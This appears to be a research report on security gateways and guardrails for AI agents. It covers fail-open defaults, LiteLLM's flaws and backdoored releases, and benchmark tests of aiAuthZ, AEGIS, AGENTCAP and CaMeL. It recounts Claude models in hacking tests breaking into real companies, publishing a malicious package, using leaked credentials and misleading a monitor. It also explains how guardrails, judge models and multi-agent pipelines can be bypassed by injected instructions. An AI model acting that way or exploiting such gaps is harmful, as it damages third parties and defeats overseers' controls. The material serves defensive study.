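| Tuesday: the agent tries to transfer the project | Refused | Goes through |
| How people learn that the policy is out of date | Someone who needs the new tool asks for it | Someone reads the release notes, or the project disappears |

The list of allowed tools protects the project only if it names individual tools. A rule that allows everything from the GitLab server would also allow the new tool. Neither list helps if an update changes what an existing tool does but keeps its name.

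A spelling mistake in a list of forbidden calls can let those calls through. In Claude Code, an organisation can block forbidden calls with a hook that runs before each tool call. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a pattern meant to cover all of a server's tools must end in a wildcard. Without it, the pattern matches no tool, so the hook never runs and blocks nothing. The same mistake in a list of allowed tools would allow nothing, and the first person to use the agent would notice.

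AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers an agent gateway called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway. According to AWS's documentation, once an administrator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every tool call that the policy does not permit, and a single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The research gateway aiAuthZ also refuses unlisted tools.

### Safe defaults for four situations

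| Situation | Safe default |
|---|---|
| No rule matches the request | Refuse it, and report which permission is missing |
| The check times out or returns an error | Refuse the request, perhaps after a few retries |
| The gateway is down | Leave the agent no other route, so that nothing happens until the gateway returns |
| Nobody switched the guardrail on | Do not start the agent until a test request has shown that the guardrail works |

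A running gateway can refuse a request that it has no rule for or could not check. If the gateway is down, safety depends on the network and on who holds the credentials. A guardrail that nobody switched on is the hardest to notice, because it produces neither refusals nor errors.

### When a check times out or returns an error

Vendors disagree about what the default should be when a gateway fails or has no rule. LiteLLM, a gateway for model traffic, can send each request to an outside guardrail service for a verdict. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* describes how to connect a custom service, and its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* covers a commercial service that scores conversations for policy violations. Microsoft offers a similar connection in preview for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents.

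| Check | Default when the check fails | Can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Custom guardrail service in LiteLLM | Refuses the request | Yes |
| Gray Swan's Cygnal in LiteLLM | Lets the request through and logs the failure | Yes |
| External threat detection in Copilot Studio | Lets the tool run if no verdict arrives within one second | Yes |
| Hook before a tool call in Claude Code | Usually passes the call on to the normal permission rules | Yes, for hooks that run a command or call a web service |

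LiteLLM's two defaults are opposites. When a custom guardrail service fails, LiteLLM refuses the request by default, on the grounds that a guardrail is usually a security control, and it warns that the most permissive setting is "a complete bypass on failure". For Cygnal, the default is to fail open, and the recommended configuration keeps that setting. An operator who knows how one guardrail behaves could easily assume that the other behaves the same way.

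In Claude Code, a failed hook does not approve the call, so a permission prompt may still stop it. But Anthropic warns that a policy hook with a wrong file path or a crashing script "lets everything through". A hook that runs can also fail this way, because programs conventionally report failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code normally blocks the action only on exit code 2. Since version 2.1.295, an operator can set a hook to block the action whenever the hook fails.

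The default can also change for reasons that have little to do with the policy. On a Windows computer without Git Bash, a command-line program that comes with Git for Windows, some failed hooks do block the call. If someone later installs Git for Windows, those hooks can let the call through when they fail, unless the operator has explicitly set them to block it.

Product labels are also unreliable. Mend's *Error handling*, the documentation for another guardrail product, uses "fail-safe" for a default that lets a request continue when a guardrail fails, which is unsafe in the 1975 sense of the term.

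There is little first-hand evidence that these defaults have caused harm. The vendors' documentation describes what would happen after a failure, but gives no failure rates and no case in which an agent did damage because a check timed out. This does not show that such cases are rare, since a request let through during a failure looks like any other successful request and may leave only a line in a log.

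### When the gateway is down or nobody switched it on

If the gateway holds the only credential and provides the only network route, an outage stops the agent without any special setting. If the agent has another route, people may switch to it during the outage and, as Lyzr warns, never switch back.

Claude Code's sandbox has a similar problem at start-up. If a required component is missing or the platform does not support the sandbox, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, according to Anthropic. Organisations that require the sandbox can make Claude Code exit instead.

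A guardrail can also exist in a configuration file and never run. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* says that a guardrail runs on every request only if the operator turns on a setting that is off by default. Otherwise, it runs only when something selects it, such as the request itself or the settings of the user's key. Before version 1.111.0, LiteLLM did not check guardrail names when an administrator saved them to a key, so a typo could assign a guardrail that did not exist. A mistake in the configuration file's setting for which requests to scan is safer, because an invalid value makes the guardrail scan all of them.

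Log-only modes can also create the impression of protection. In AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, the log-only mode records whether the gateway would have refused each tool call but does not refuse any. This is useful for trying out a policy, but if nobody changes the mode afterwards, the gateway keeps logging decisions without enforcing them.

An operator can find these problems by sending a harmless request that the policy forbids and checking that the gateway refuses it. The test is worth repeating after every update, which can change a default or add a tool.

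### A test network that was open by mistake

The best-documented failure of this kind in 2026 involved a network boundary. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the tests. In each prompt, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and was asked to retrieve a hidden string from a fictional target, but the environments had a working internet connection.

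- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and, in four separate runs, attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.
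- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the system was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode, however, the model usually continued.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found this case only in August and has studied it less closely.

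Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Nobody had properly checked the routes to the internet before the tests, and no monitor could stop a run in progress. Like OpenAI and AISI, Anthropic had switched off the filters against hacking, so containment depended largely on the environment's configuration.

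The mistake stayed hidden because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, nobody had cause to complain. The tests still ran with an unwanted internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed it until July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

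If the network had blocked all outgoing connections except those explicitly permitted, the same misunderstanding would have left the environment without internet access. A tester who needed the internet would have seen an error and asked for access. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended.

The refusal would have had to cover every machine in the exercise, because Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during its task. It would not have prevented the UK AI Security Institute's incident, where the access was deliberate. It is also not enough if a permitted service can make requests for the agent, as OpenAI's package service did.

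In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had been misinformed, but it revised this judgement in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 read the tool results from its run one at a time, they judged 79% likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

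Instructions were an unreliable substitute for a closed network, whose rules do not weaken as a conversation continues. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time three turns later.

Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Failing closed does not help when a check runs normally but gives the wrong result.

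Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes among its repairs that hacking tests should run without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as facts that may turn out to be false.

Anthropic had already set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security programme that began in April. But it overlooked evaluations in that programme, especially those run by outside parties. An organisation that adopts fail-safe defaults therefore also has to find out which of its partners' systems those defaults do not cover.

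### Proving that a guardrail ran

Anthropic can require its partners to verify their settings, but someone who uses a stranger's agent over the internet normally has to take the developer's word that it has a guardrail. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user check. The system relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It also uses hashes, short fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes.

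1. The developer publishes the code of a program, *f*, that contains the guardrail and handles everything that goes into and comes out of the agent.
2. The developer loads *f* into the isolated area, and the platform records a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the program.
3. The developer then loads the agent itself, which can stay secret because *m* does not cover it.
4. When a user sends an input *x*, *f* runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response *r*. It also computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the platform signs a document that contains *m* and *d*.
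5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published code, and compares *d* with the hash of the input and response.

If everything matches, the published program produced this response to this input. Since the code is public, an expert can also read it to see what the program does when the guardrail returns an error.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw agents on AWS. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and the user's check detected every change. The isolated area made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost $0.19 per hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one.

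The proof does not show that the guardrail made the right decision. In the experiments, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 found only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for harmful answers that it will accept. If *f* has a flaw, the secret agent might bypass the guardrail from inside. Jin and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by letting developers add only prompts, not executable code.

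Users also have to trust AWS to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran at an outside provider, so the proof covered the code that called the provider but not what happened there. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

The system also depends on what users do when a proof is missing. In the demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users had to request the proof in the chat. Anyone who acts on an answer without a proof still has to rely on the developer's word.

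### Outages and approval fatigue

Refusing requests when a guardrail fails can stop all of a company's agents if they depend on the same guardrail service. A failure can also waste finished work, because LiteLLM may have to discard an answer that the model has already produced. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* quotes the AWS console's advice to administrators to test policies in log-only mode first, "to avoid unintended denials". People who cannot work because of a guardrail also have a strong reason to switch it off.

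If the gateway instead asks a person to decide, that person may approve requests by reflex, as South expects. Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue. A system that asks whenever it is unsure may therefore end up allowing nearly everything. The vendors give no figures for how often refusals or prompts lead people to abandon a guardrail, but both effects are plausible enough that designers should plan for them.

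LiteLLM can avoid some refusals by repeating a check up to five times after a timeout or lost connection. This helps with brief faults but not with a service that stays down. With a five-second limit per attempt and one retry, the delay is at most 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 seconds. If the retry also fails, the gateway refuses by default.

Operators can also set different defaults for different checks. In Claude Code, they choose for each hook whether its failure blocks the action. A team could block shell commands when the security hook fails, but let work continue when a code-formatting hook fails. AWS lets administrators test a single new policy in log-only mode while the existing ones stay in force.

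The main response to approval fatigue is to ask users less often. Within a sandbox, an agent can run many commands without a prompt because the sandbox limits the damage they can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that attaches the GitHub credential only after checking that the agent is sending code only to the branch, or working copy, that the user configured. A precise automatic check like this can replace a question the user would probably answer by reflex.

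If an organisation still chooses to fail open, an alert for every unchecked request at least makes the failure visible. LiteLLM logs each bypass at its critical level when the guardrail is a custom service. The alert comes too late to prevent the action, so failing open suits actions that are harmless or easy to undo.

A gateway that refuses by default also has to give the agent an acceptable way to stop. In Anthropic's incidents, two models looked for other targets when they could not reach the intended one, and another could not abort its task. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable before running it. For everyday agents, the equivalent is an error message with instructions to report the refusal and end the task.

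## Is the gateway simple enough to be trusted?

An error in the gateway's own code can undo a correct policy. Suppose the gateway in the GitLab example accepts certain malformed keys as valid. Everyone with a proper key still gets the right verdict, so nobody complains, and the error remains until someone looks for it or exploits it.

The 1975 argument for economy of mechanism is about errors like this one. Normal use does not reveal them, so the mechanism has to be small enough to inspect.

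LiteLLM, the gateway for model traffic, had two errors of this kind in 2026. In one, the code that checks callers' keys could treat a caller's text as a database command. In the other, someone without a key could access the gateway's management functions under three specific conditions. Outsiders reported both errors, one through a programme that pays for such reports, and LiteLLM has fixed them.

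### What a gateway contains

Commercial gateways do more than check requests. LiteLLM, for example, puts model, tool and agent gateways under one set of controls, which also handles credentials, spending and audit records. The table lists the parts of a typical gateway and what could happen if each one failed.

| Part | Its job | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Key check | Identifies the caller | A stranger gets someone else's permissions |
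| Policy rules and the program that applies them | Allow or refuse the request | A forbidden request goes through |
| Credential store | Holds the keys for model providers and tools | A thief can act without asking the gateway |
| Content classifier | Scores text for danger or secrets | A forbidden request goes through, if the policy relies on the score |
| Routing | Picks the model or server | An approved request may go to the wrong place |
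| Logging and cost tracking | Record what happened | The verdict stands, but the record may be wrong or leak secrets |
| Plug-ins | Add features | Depends on what they can access |

The trusted computing base always includes the first three parts and the host's operating system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds the isolation mechanisms.

The gateway's verdict can be trusted without trusting the logging code, provided that code runs separately and has no access to keys. If logging shares memory with the key check, a flaw in either can affect both. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its logs could contain callers' credentials in readable form. This happened when a custom guardrail returned the whole request with its verdict, and the logging code recorded everything it received. Anyone with access to the organisation's monitoring data could then see the credentials. LiteLLM fixed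 the problem but lists its duration as unknown.

The leak came from the interaction between a particular guardrail and the logging code, so someone who inspected only one of them could have missed it. Even seven parts form 21 pairs that might interact badly.

### A flaw in Model Context Protocol software

A gateway also inherits the flaws of the libraries it uses. On 15 April 2026, OX Security published an advisory about Anthropic's software development kit for the Model Context Protocol. The component that starts a local tool server ran whatever command it received. LiteLLM used this component in its functions for adding and testing tool servers, so anyone with a valid gateway key could have run commands on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM now restricts these functions to administrators.

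LiteLLM stresses that nobody could exploit the flaw without a key. That is less reassuring for a gateway that oversees agents, because each agent behind it has a key.

Kodathala cites an earlier flaw of the same kind, a 2025 vulnerability in other widely used MCP software that let attackers run code remotely and scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

### One store for everyone's keys

Keeping the real credentials on the gateway gives agents little reason to bypass it, but also makes it a valuable target. LiteLLM handles keys for every provider it connects to, so a compromise exposes all of them, as NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out. Encrypting the stored keys protects them if the disk is stolen, but the running gateway must still be able to decrypt them. Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's host defeats aiAuthZ.

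An organisation can limit the damage by applying least privilege, such as by using narrow, short-lived credentials and a separate gateway for each team. It also helps if the gateway can do little besides its job, unlike OpenAI's package service, which could contact arbitrary addresses for the agents that took it over.

### The backdoored releases of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a server outside the victim's control.

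The weakness was in the system that built and published LiteLLM. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three causes: all build steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials, and LiteLLM ran the security scanner Trivy there without locking it to a specific version. The scanner therefore had more access than it needed, and a compromised copy could read the credentials.

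Kodathala repeats a secondary report that users downloaded the backdoored versions about 47,000 times in three hours. The first-hand data do not support pairing that count with that duration. The count probably comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which found 46,996 downloads in PyPI's logs, but over 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads and puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's account gives about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* implies about three hours.

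PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine. They also fit FutureSearch's count reasonably well if the packages stayed online longer than FutureSearch believed. The download rates are about 780 a minute over PyPI's window and 1,020 a minute over FutureSearch's.

The number of downloads does not measure the number of victims, because automatic build systems often install the same package repeatedly, and one of the two versions did harm only where the gateway was loaded. Organisations that ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because that image specified exact versions of its components. But some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM themselves. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it directly, and 88% of them would have allowed a malicious version to be installed.

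FutureSearch attributes the discovery to a bug in the malware, which kept starting copies of itself. If the malware had worked as intended, the gateway would probably have seemed normal to its users for longer.

LiteLLM replaced the affected credentials, paused releases and hired outside firms to investigate the attack and audit the gateway. It also rebuilt its release system. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* reports that tests and security scans now run in isolated environments, that publishing to PyPI requires no long-lived credential, and that LiteLLM signs its container images so users can confirm their origin.

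### The second compromise, in October

On 21 October, the rebuilt system built, signed and published another malicious version. The signature correctly showed that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, so checking it would not have revealed the attack.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff removed the file and noted that the key had to be revoked, but nobody revoked it. The platform only needed to propose code changes, yet it held a token with the full authority of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. An attacker used the exposed key to get that token on 10 October, then collected two engineers' tokens.

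A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens for two engineers. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

The package was on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. LiteLLM locked its registries, removed almost everyone from its GitHub organisation, replaced its signing key and began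 revoking every token in its internal systems.

Neither attack exploited an error in the gateway's code, so both could also have succeeded against a gateway with a tenth as much code. The attacks show that the trusted computing base includes the people and systems that produce the gateway, which inspecting the finished program does not cover.

Customers can partly protect themselves. PyPI recommends pinning exact versions and waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. That wait would have avoided all three malicious versions, since PyPI removed each within hours. But it would also delay fixes for flaws like those in LiteLLM's key check, so PyPI advises users to also scan for vulnerabilities. Because attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from its published fix, LiteLLM has announced a private registry that will deliver the most urgent fixes to organisations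 before the details become public.

### When the judge is a language model

Some gateways use a language model to check whether a request is acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with the principle of economy of mechanism, even when there is little code around the model.

To verify a mechanism, an inspector needs a precise statement of what it should do and a way to confirm that it always does it. Both are easy for the rule "the issue number must be 745", but an instruction telling a judge model to refuse harmful comments is vague, and nobody can trace how the model will treat every possible comment. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the same prompt can produce different outputs, because the software chooses a model's words partly at random.

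In "Ring-0 by Default", Li and colleagues apply Anderson's three requirements to several kinds of defence. They rate a monitor that depends on a model as only partly verifiable, even if it runs outside the agent, and rate systems that enforce rules in a formal language as verifiable. They also cite seL4, an operating-system core, as evidence that engineers can show a real mechanism to be correct if it is small enough.

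The judge also reads text that the agent can influence. Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor receives the text of the action it is judging, so the monitor is "outside the agent but not outside the data". A rule that compares numbers also receives text from the agent, but no wording can make it treat 746 as equal to 745. The experiment shows that the agent's text reaches the judge, but it does not measure how often that text changes a verdict.

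An agent's text can mislead a judge even if nobody intends it, as Mythos 5's reasoning did with one of Anthropic's monitors.

### One per cent, many times over

Suppose a judge misses 1% of forbidden actions and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of at least one miss in *n* forbidden attempts is

P(at least one miss) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 attempts this is 1 − 0.366, or about 63%, and for 500 attempts about 99%. Keeping the risk at 1% over 500 attempts would require a judge that misses only about one forbidden action in 50,000.

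Only forbidden attempts create this risk, so an agent that makes 500 ordinary calls does not add to it. But some judges have miss rates well above 1%. Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe content in the proof-of-guardrail experiments.

A judge tends to make the same mistake on similar requests, so real misses are not independent. If a judge always misses one of 100 kinds of forbidden action and always catches the rest, an agent that picks a kind at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of getting through, while an agent that tries each kind once is certain to succeed. The judge's miss rate is 1% in both cases, so the formula gives 63% for both.

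An attacker or a determined agent behaves more like the second case. Christodorescu and colleagues note that attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but break the policy. Each refusal may help guide the search, and a successful request can be reused. If agents can exchange messages, as they did at OpenAI, they may all be able to use what one of them discovers.

Correlated errors also weaken the case for adding a second judge. If two judges each miss 1% of forbidden actions and their errors are independent, both will miss the same action one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If both use the same model or learned from similar data, they probably miss many of the same actions, and the combined miss rate could be close to 1%.

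A better use of a small program is to count refusals. If the gateway stops the agent after five forbidden attempts, the formula gives a risk of about 5%. The agent can still get through on its first try, but it has much less opportunity to search for a way through. The limit must also cover new sessions and sub-agents, or the agent could use them to restart the count.

### What fixed rules cannot express

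A policy such as "Do not share sensitive data" still needs judgement. Suppose the agent's comment on issue 745 mentions that a customer's payments keep failing. This may be fine if only the support team can read the issue, but not if the project is public. A rule can detect a credit card number or block everything from a customer file, but it can't easily detect a customer described in ordinary words or determine whether the readers need to know.

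Without a model as a judge, the organisation has to either block many useful comments or accept leaks that no rule describes. Even a judge that misses many of those leaks could stop some of them. The objection to models as judges is therefore strongest where a fixed rule could do the same job.

How much damage a mistaken judge can do depends on how the gateway combines its verdict with the rules. Let R mean that the fixed rules permit an action and J that the judge permits it:

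- With "R and J", the judge can only add refusals. If the agent deceives it, the fixed rules still hold.
- With "R or J", the judge can grant exceptions. If the agent deceives it, it can permit anything the gateway is able to do.

The first arrangement keeps the judge out of the trusted computing base for every limit that the rules express. The organisation still relies on the judge for sensitive data expressed in ordinary words.

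### A model proposes, a small program decides

In aiAuthZ, the model proposes tool calls, and a fixed program, the gateway, allows or refuses them without using a model to interpret any text. The gateway returns a refusal as a protocol error, so the program around the model cannot treat it as a tool's result.

CaMeL and FIDES apply the same division to a whole task, since conventional software analyses the model's program before it runs.

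The deciding program can also use facts from outside the conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of SkillFence, which corrects voice assistants when they misunderstand a request and choose the wrong third-party service. It uses the user's browsing history and installed apps, which do not depend on how the model interpreted the words.

These designs reduce how much judgement has to be trusted, but the software that makes the decision may still be large. When a system tracks labels on data, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and everything that propagates them as part of the trusted computing base. Even a short program can enforce a policy with thousands of rules, which somebody has to inspect.

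Routing, dashboards and cost tracking can move out of the gateway into separate processes that never receive provider keys, leaving one small service to check keys, apply the policy and release credentials. By default, aiAuthZ goes further and returns only a verdict, leaving the agent's runtime to carry out the call. This keeps the gateway simpler but relies on the runtime to enforce the verdict, which an agent that controls the runtime could bypass. If the gateway keeps the credentials and forwards approved calls itself, a refusal is much harder to bypass, but more of the gateway's code has to be correct.

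## Do gateways built on these principles work, and can they contain capable agents?

A gateway that refused every request would stop every attack but make the agent useless. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), studies almost always leave out wrongful refusals. The paper recommends reporting them alongside blocked attacks, on the same realistic tasks.

The prototype in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) is an extreme case because it carries out nothing and turns the agent's proposals into drafts for a person to review. It completed no unsafe action in 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, but for the same reason it fully completed none of the 108 harmless tasks. Much of the protection came from not carrying out the drafts, since 40 of those it accepted went beyond what the user wanted.

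### Fifteen models behind one gateway

To test aiAuthZ, Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, chat, files and a shell. Kodathala ran each attack five times on each of 15 models, and counted a model as refusing an attack only if it made no dangerous call in any of the five runs.

By this strict standard, Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. Qwen3 Max refused one of the four attacks it was tested on, and its provider's rate limits prevented the other tests. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool with any model.

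The zero is less impressive than it sounds because the gateway treated every request as coming from someone other than the agent's owner, and its policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner. Kodathala acknowledges that such a policy is certain to refuse. The result is still useful because it did not vary with the model, even though the models' own refusals varied widely.

In a second comparison, on nine case studies from *Agents of Chaos*, aiAuthZ blocked all nine attacks, while a policy that checked arguments but not the sender's identity blocked four. In the five attacks that policy missed, the attacker posed as the owner and used tools the owner is allowed to use. This supports the 1975 requirement for a foolproof way to identify the source of a request, although Kodathala tested a reconstruction of the arguments-only policy, not the product it imitates.

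The banking tasks in AgentDojo are harder for aiAuthZ because the user's request and the planted instruction reach the gateway under the same identity. Kodathala ran Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 task-attack combinations, with a policy that allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

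That one payment lowered the completion rate for tasks without an attack from 100% to 80%, so the sample of such tasks must have been tiny. Neither model had completed an attack without the gateway, so on this benchmark the gateway reduced task completion without reducing the number of successful attacks.

Kodathala points out that any policy with the same list of payees would have blocked the same seven calls. Nobody has yet compared aiAuthZ directly with a system that enforces similar rules inside the agent's own process, so we don't know whether the separate host made a difference. A separate host should matter most when an agent tries to change the policy or read the gateway's keys.

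aiAuthZ also judges calls one at a time, so permitted calls can still combine into harm.

### Recognising known attacks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that intercepts tool calls before they run. Code added to the agent's own program pauses each call and sends it to a gateway. The gateway checks the text in the call's arguments against 22 patterns typical of attacks, then applies the organisation's policies. It blocks calls that violate a policy, holds high-risk calls for a person to review, and lets the rest run.

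AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite that its developers assembled from documented techniques. It also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that contained an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

The perfect score mainly shows that the scanner recognises the kinds of attack its developers had in mind. AEGIS allows any call that does not look dangerous, which is the reverse of fail-safe defaults, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new variants. It also lacks complete mediation, because it does not cover calls made outside the software it has modified.

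### A token for each permitted action

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, stay closer to the 1975 principles. Before each call, the agent has to declare a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine then checks several conditions:

- The policy allows the tool for that purpose.
- The agent has obtained the permissions that must come first, such as permission to read the balance before it sends money.
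- The new permission does not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.
- Sensitive arguments have support in trusted text. The recipient of a payment, for example, must appear in the user's request or another trusted source.

If the call passes, the engine issues a signed token for that action. In the example policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. A separate component verifies the token just before the call runs. The rule on combinations partly addresses harmful sequences, if the policy's author thought of the combination.

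AGENTCAP also limits how long an agent can probe for gaps. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7. After three refusals in a row, the score is 0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the agent loses all its permissions.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on all of AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 task-attack pairs. With GPT-5.4, attack success fell from 33.2% to zero, and completion of ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, attack success fell from 45.6% to 5.1%, and completion fell by 3.1 points.

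Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to make the model write certain text, which a gateway for tool calls does not control. Others succeeded because the policy, which the gateway enforced correctly, left some tool-call arguments unprotected or did not label the source of some data.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's policies by hand, using descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, and froze them before the tests. An organisation rarely has descriptions of its users' future requests. With Progent, a model instead wrote the policies as each task arrived. On the same tasks with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP, but the agent completed only 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% under AGENTCAP. In everyday use, a gateway's effect on task completion may therefore be closer to Progent's.

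### Running the model's plan through an interpreter

In CaMeL, the model that writes the program for a task reads only the user's request. A second model reads outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, the software that carries out the program, tracks where each value came from and can check every tool call against a policy. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a step. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

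In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL's protection holds when several agents work together. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it.

All the remaining successes involved the same missing check. In a demonstration, one agent reads a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarises the result, and a third agent sends the summary to a colleague. The first two agents treat an instruction planted in the database as data and ignore it. But the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

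The repaired version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack on it succeeded. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter, which they took from CaMeL, can miss indirect dependencies. Their security argument depends on an interpreter that catches them all.

The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data, and could not add a step when the data showed it was needed.

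### Protection, lost work and delay

| System and test | Successful attacks | Lost work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, AgentDojo banking | 0% without it and 0% with it; blocked seven harmful calls | 20 points on a very small sample | At most 0.03 ms per decision |
| AEGIS, its own test suite | None of 48 | 1.2% of harmless calls | 8.3 ms per call (median) |
| AGENTCAP with GPT-5.4, all of AgentDojo | 33.2% without it, 0% with it | 7.2 points | Under 0.2 ms per check |
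| CaMeL on each agent, five models | 12.9% without it, 0.2% with it | 21.6 points, on AssetOpsBench | A second model and an interpreter |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The delays also measure different things, because the AEGIS figure includes the round trip to the gateway. All the measured delays are negligible next to the model calls in Kodathala's tests, which took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. A check that waits for a person can take much longer, up to five minutes in AEGIS.

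The larger drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks, and the size of this loss depends on the policy and the model. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, at least for CaMeL.

The benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring whether a guardrail helps. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent test without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tests against such attackers to future work, so AGENTCAP's result of zero also applies only to a fixed set of attacks.

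### How far deployed agents follow the principles

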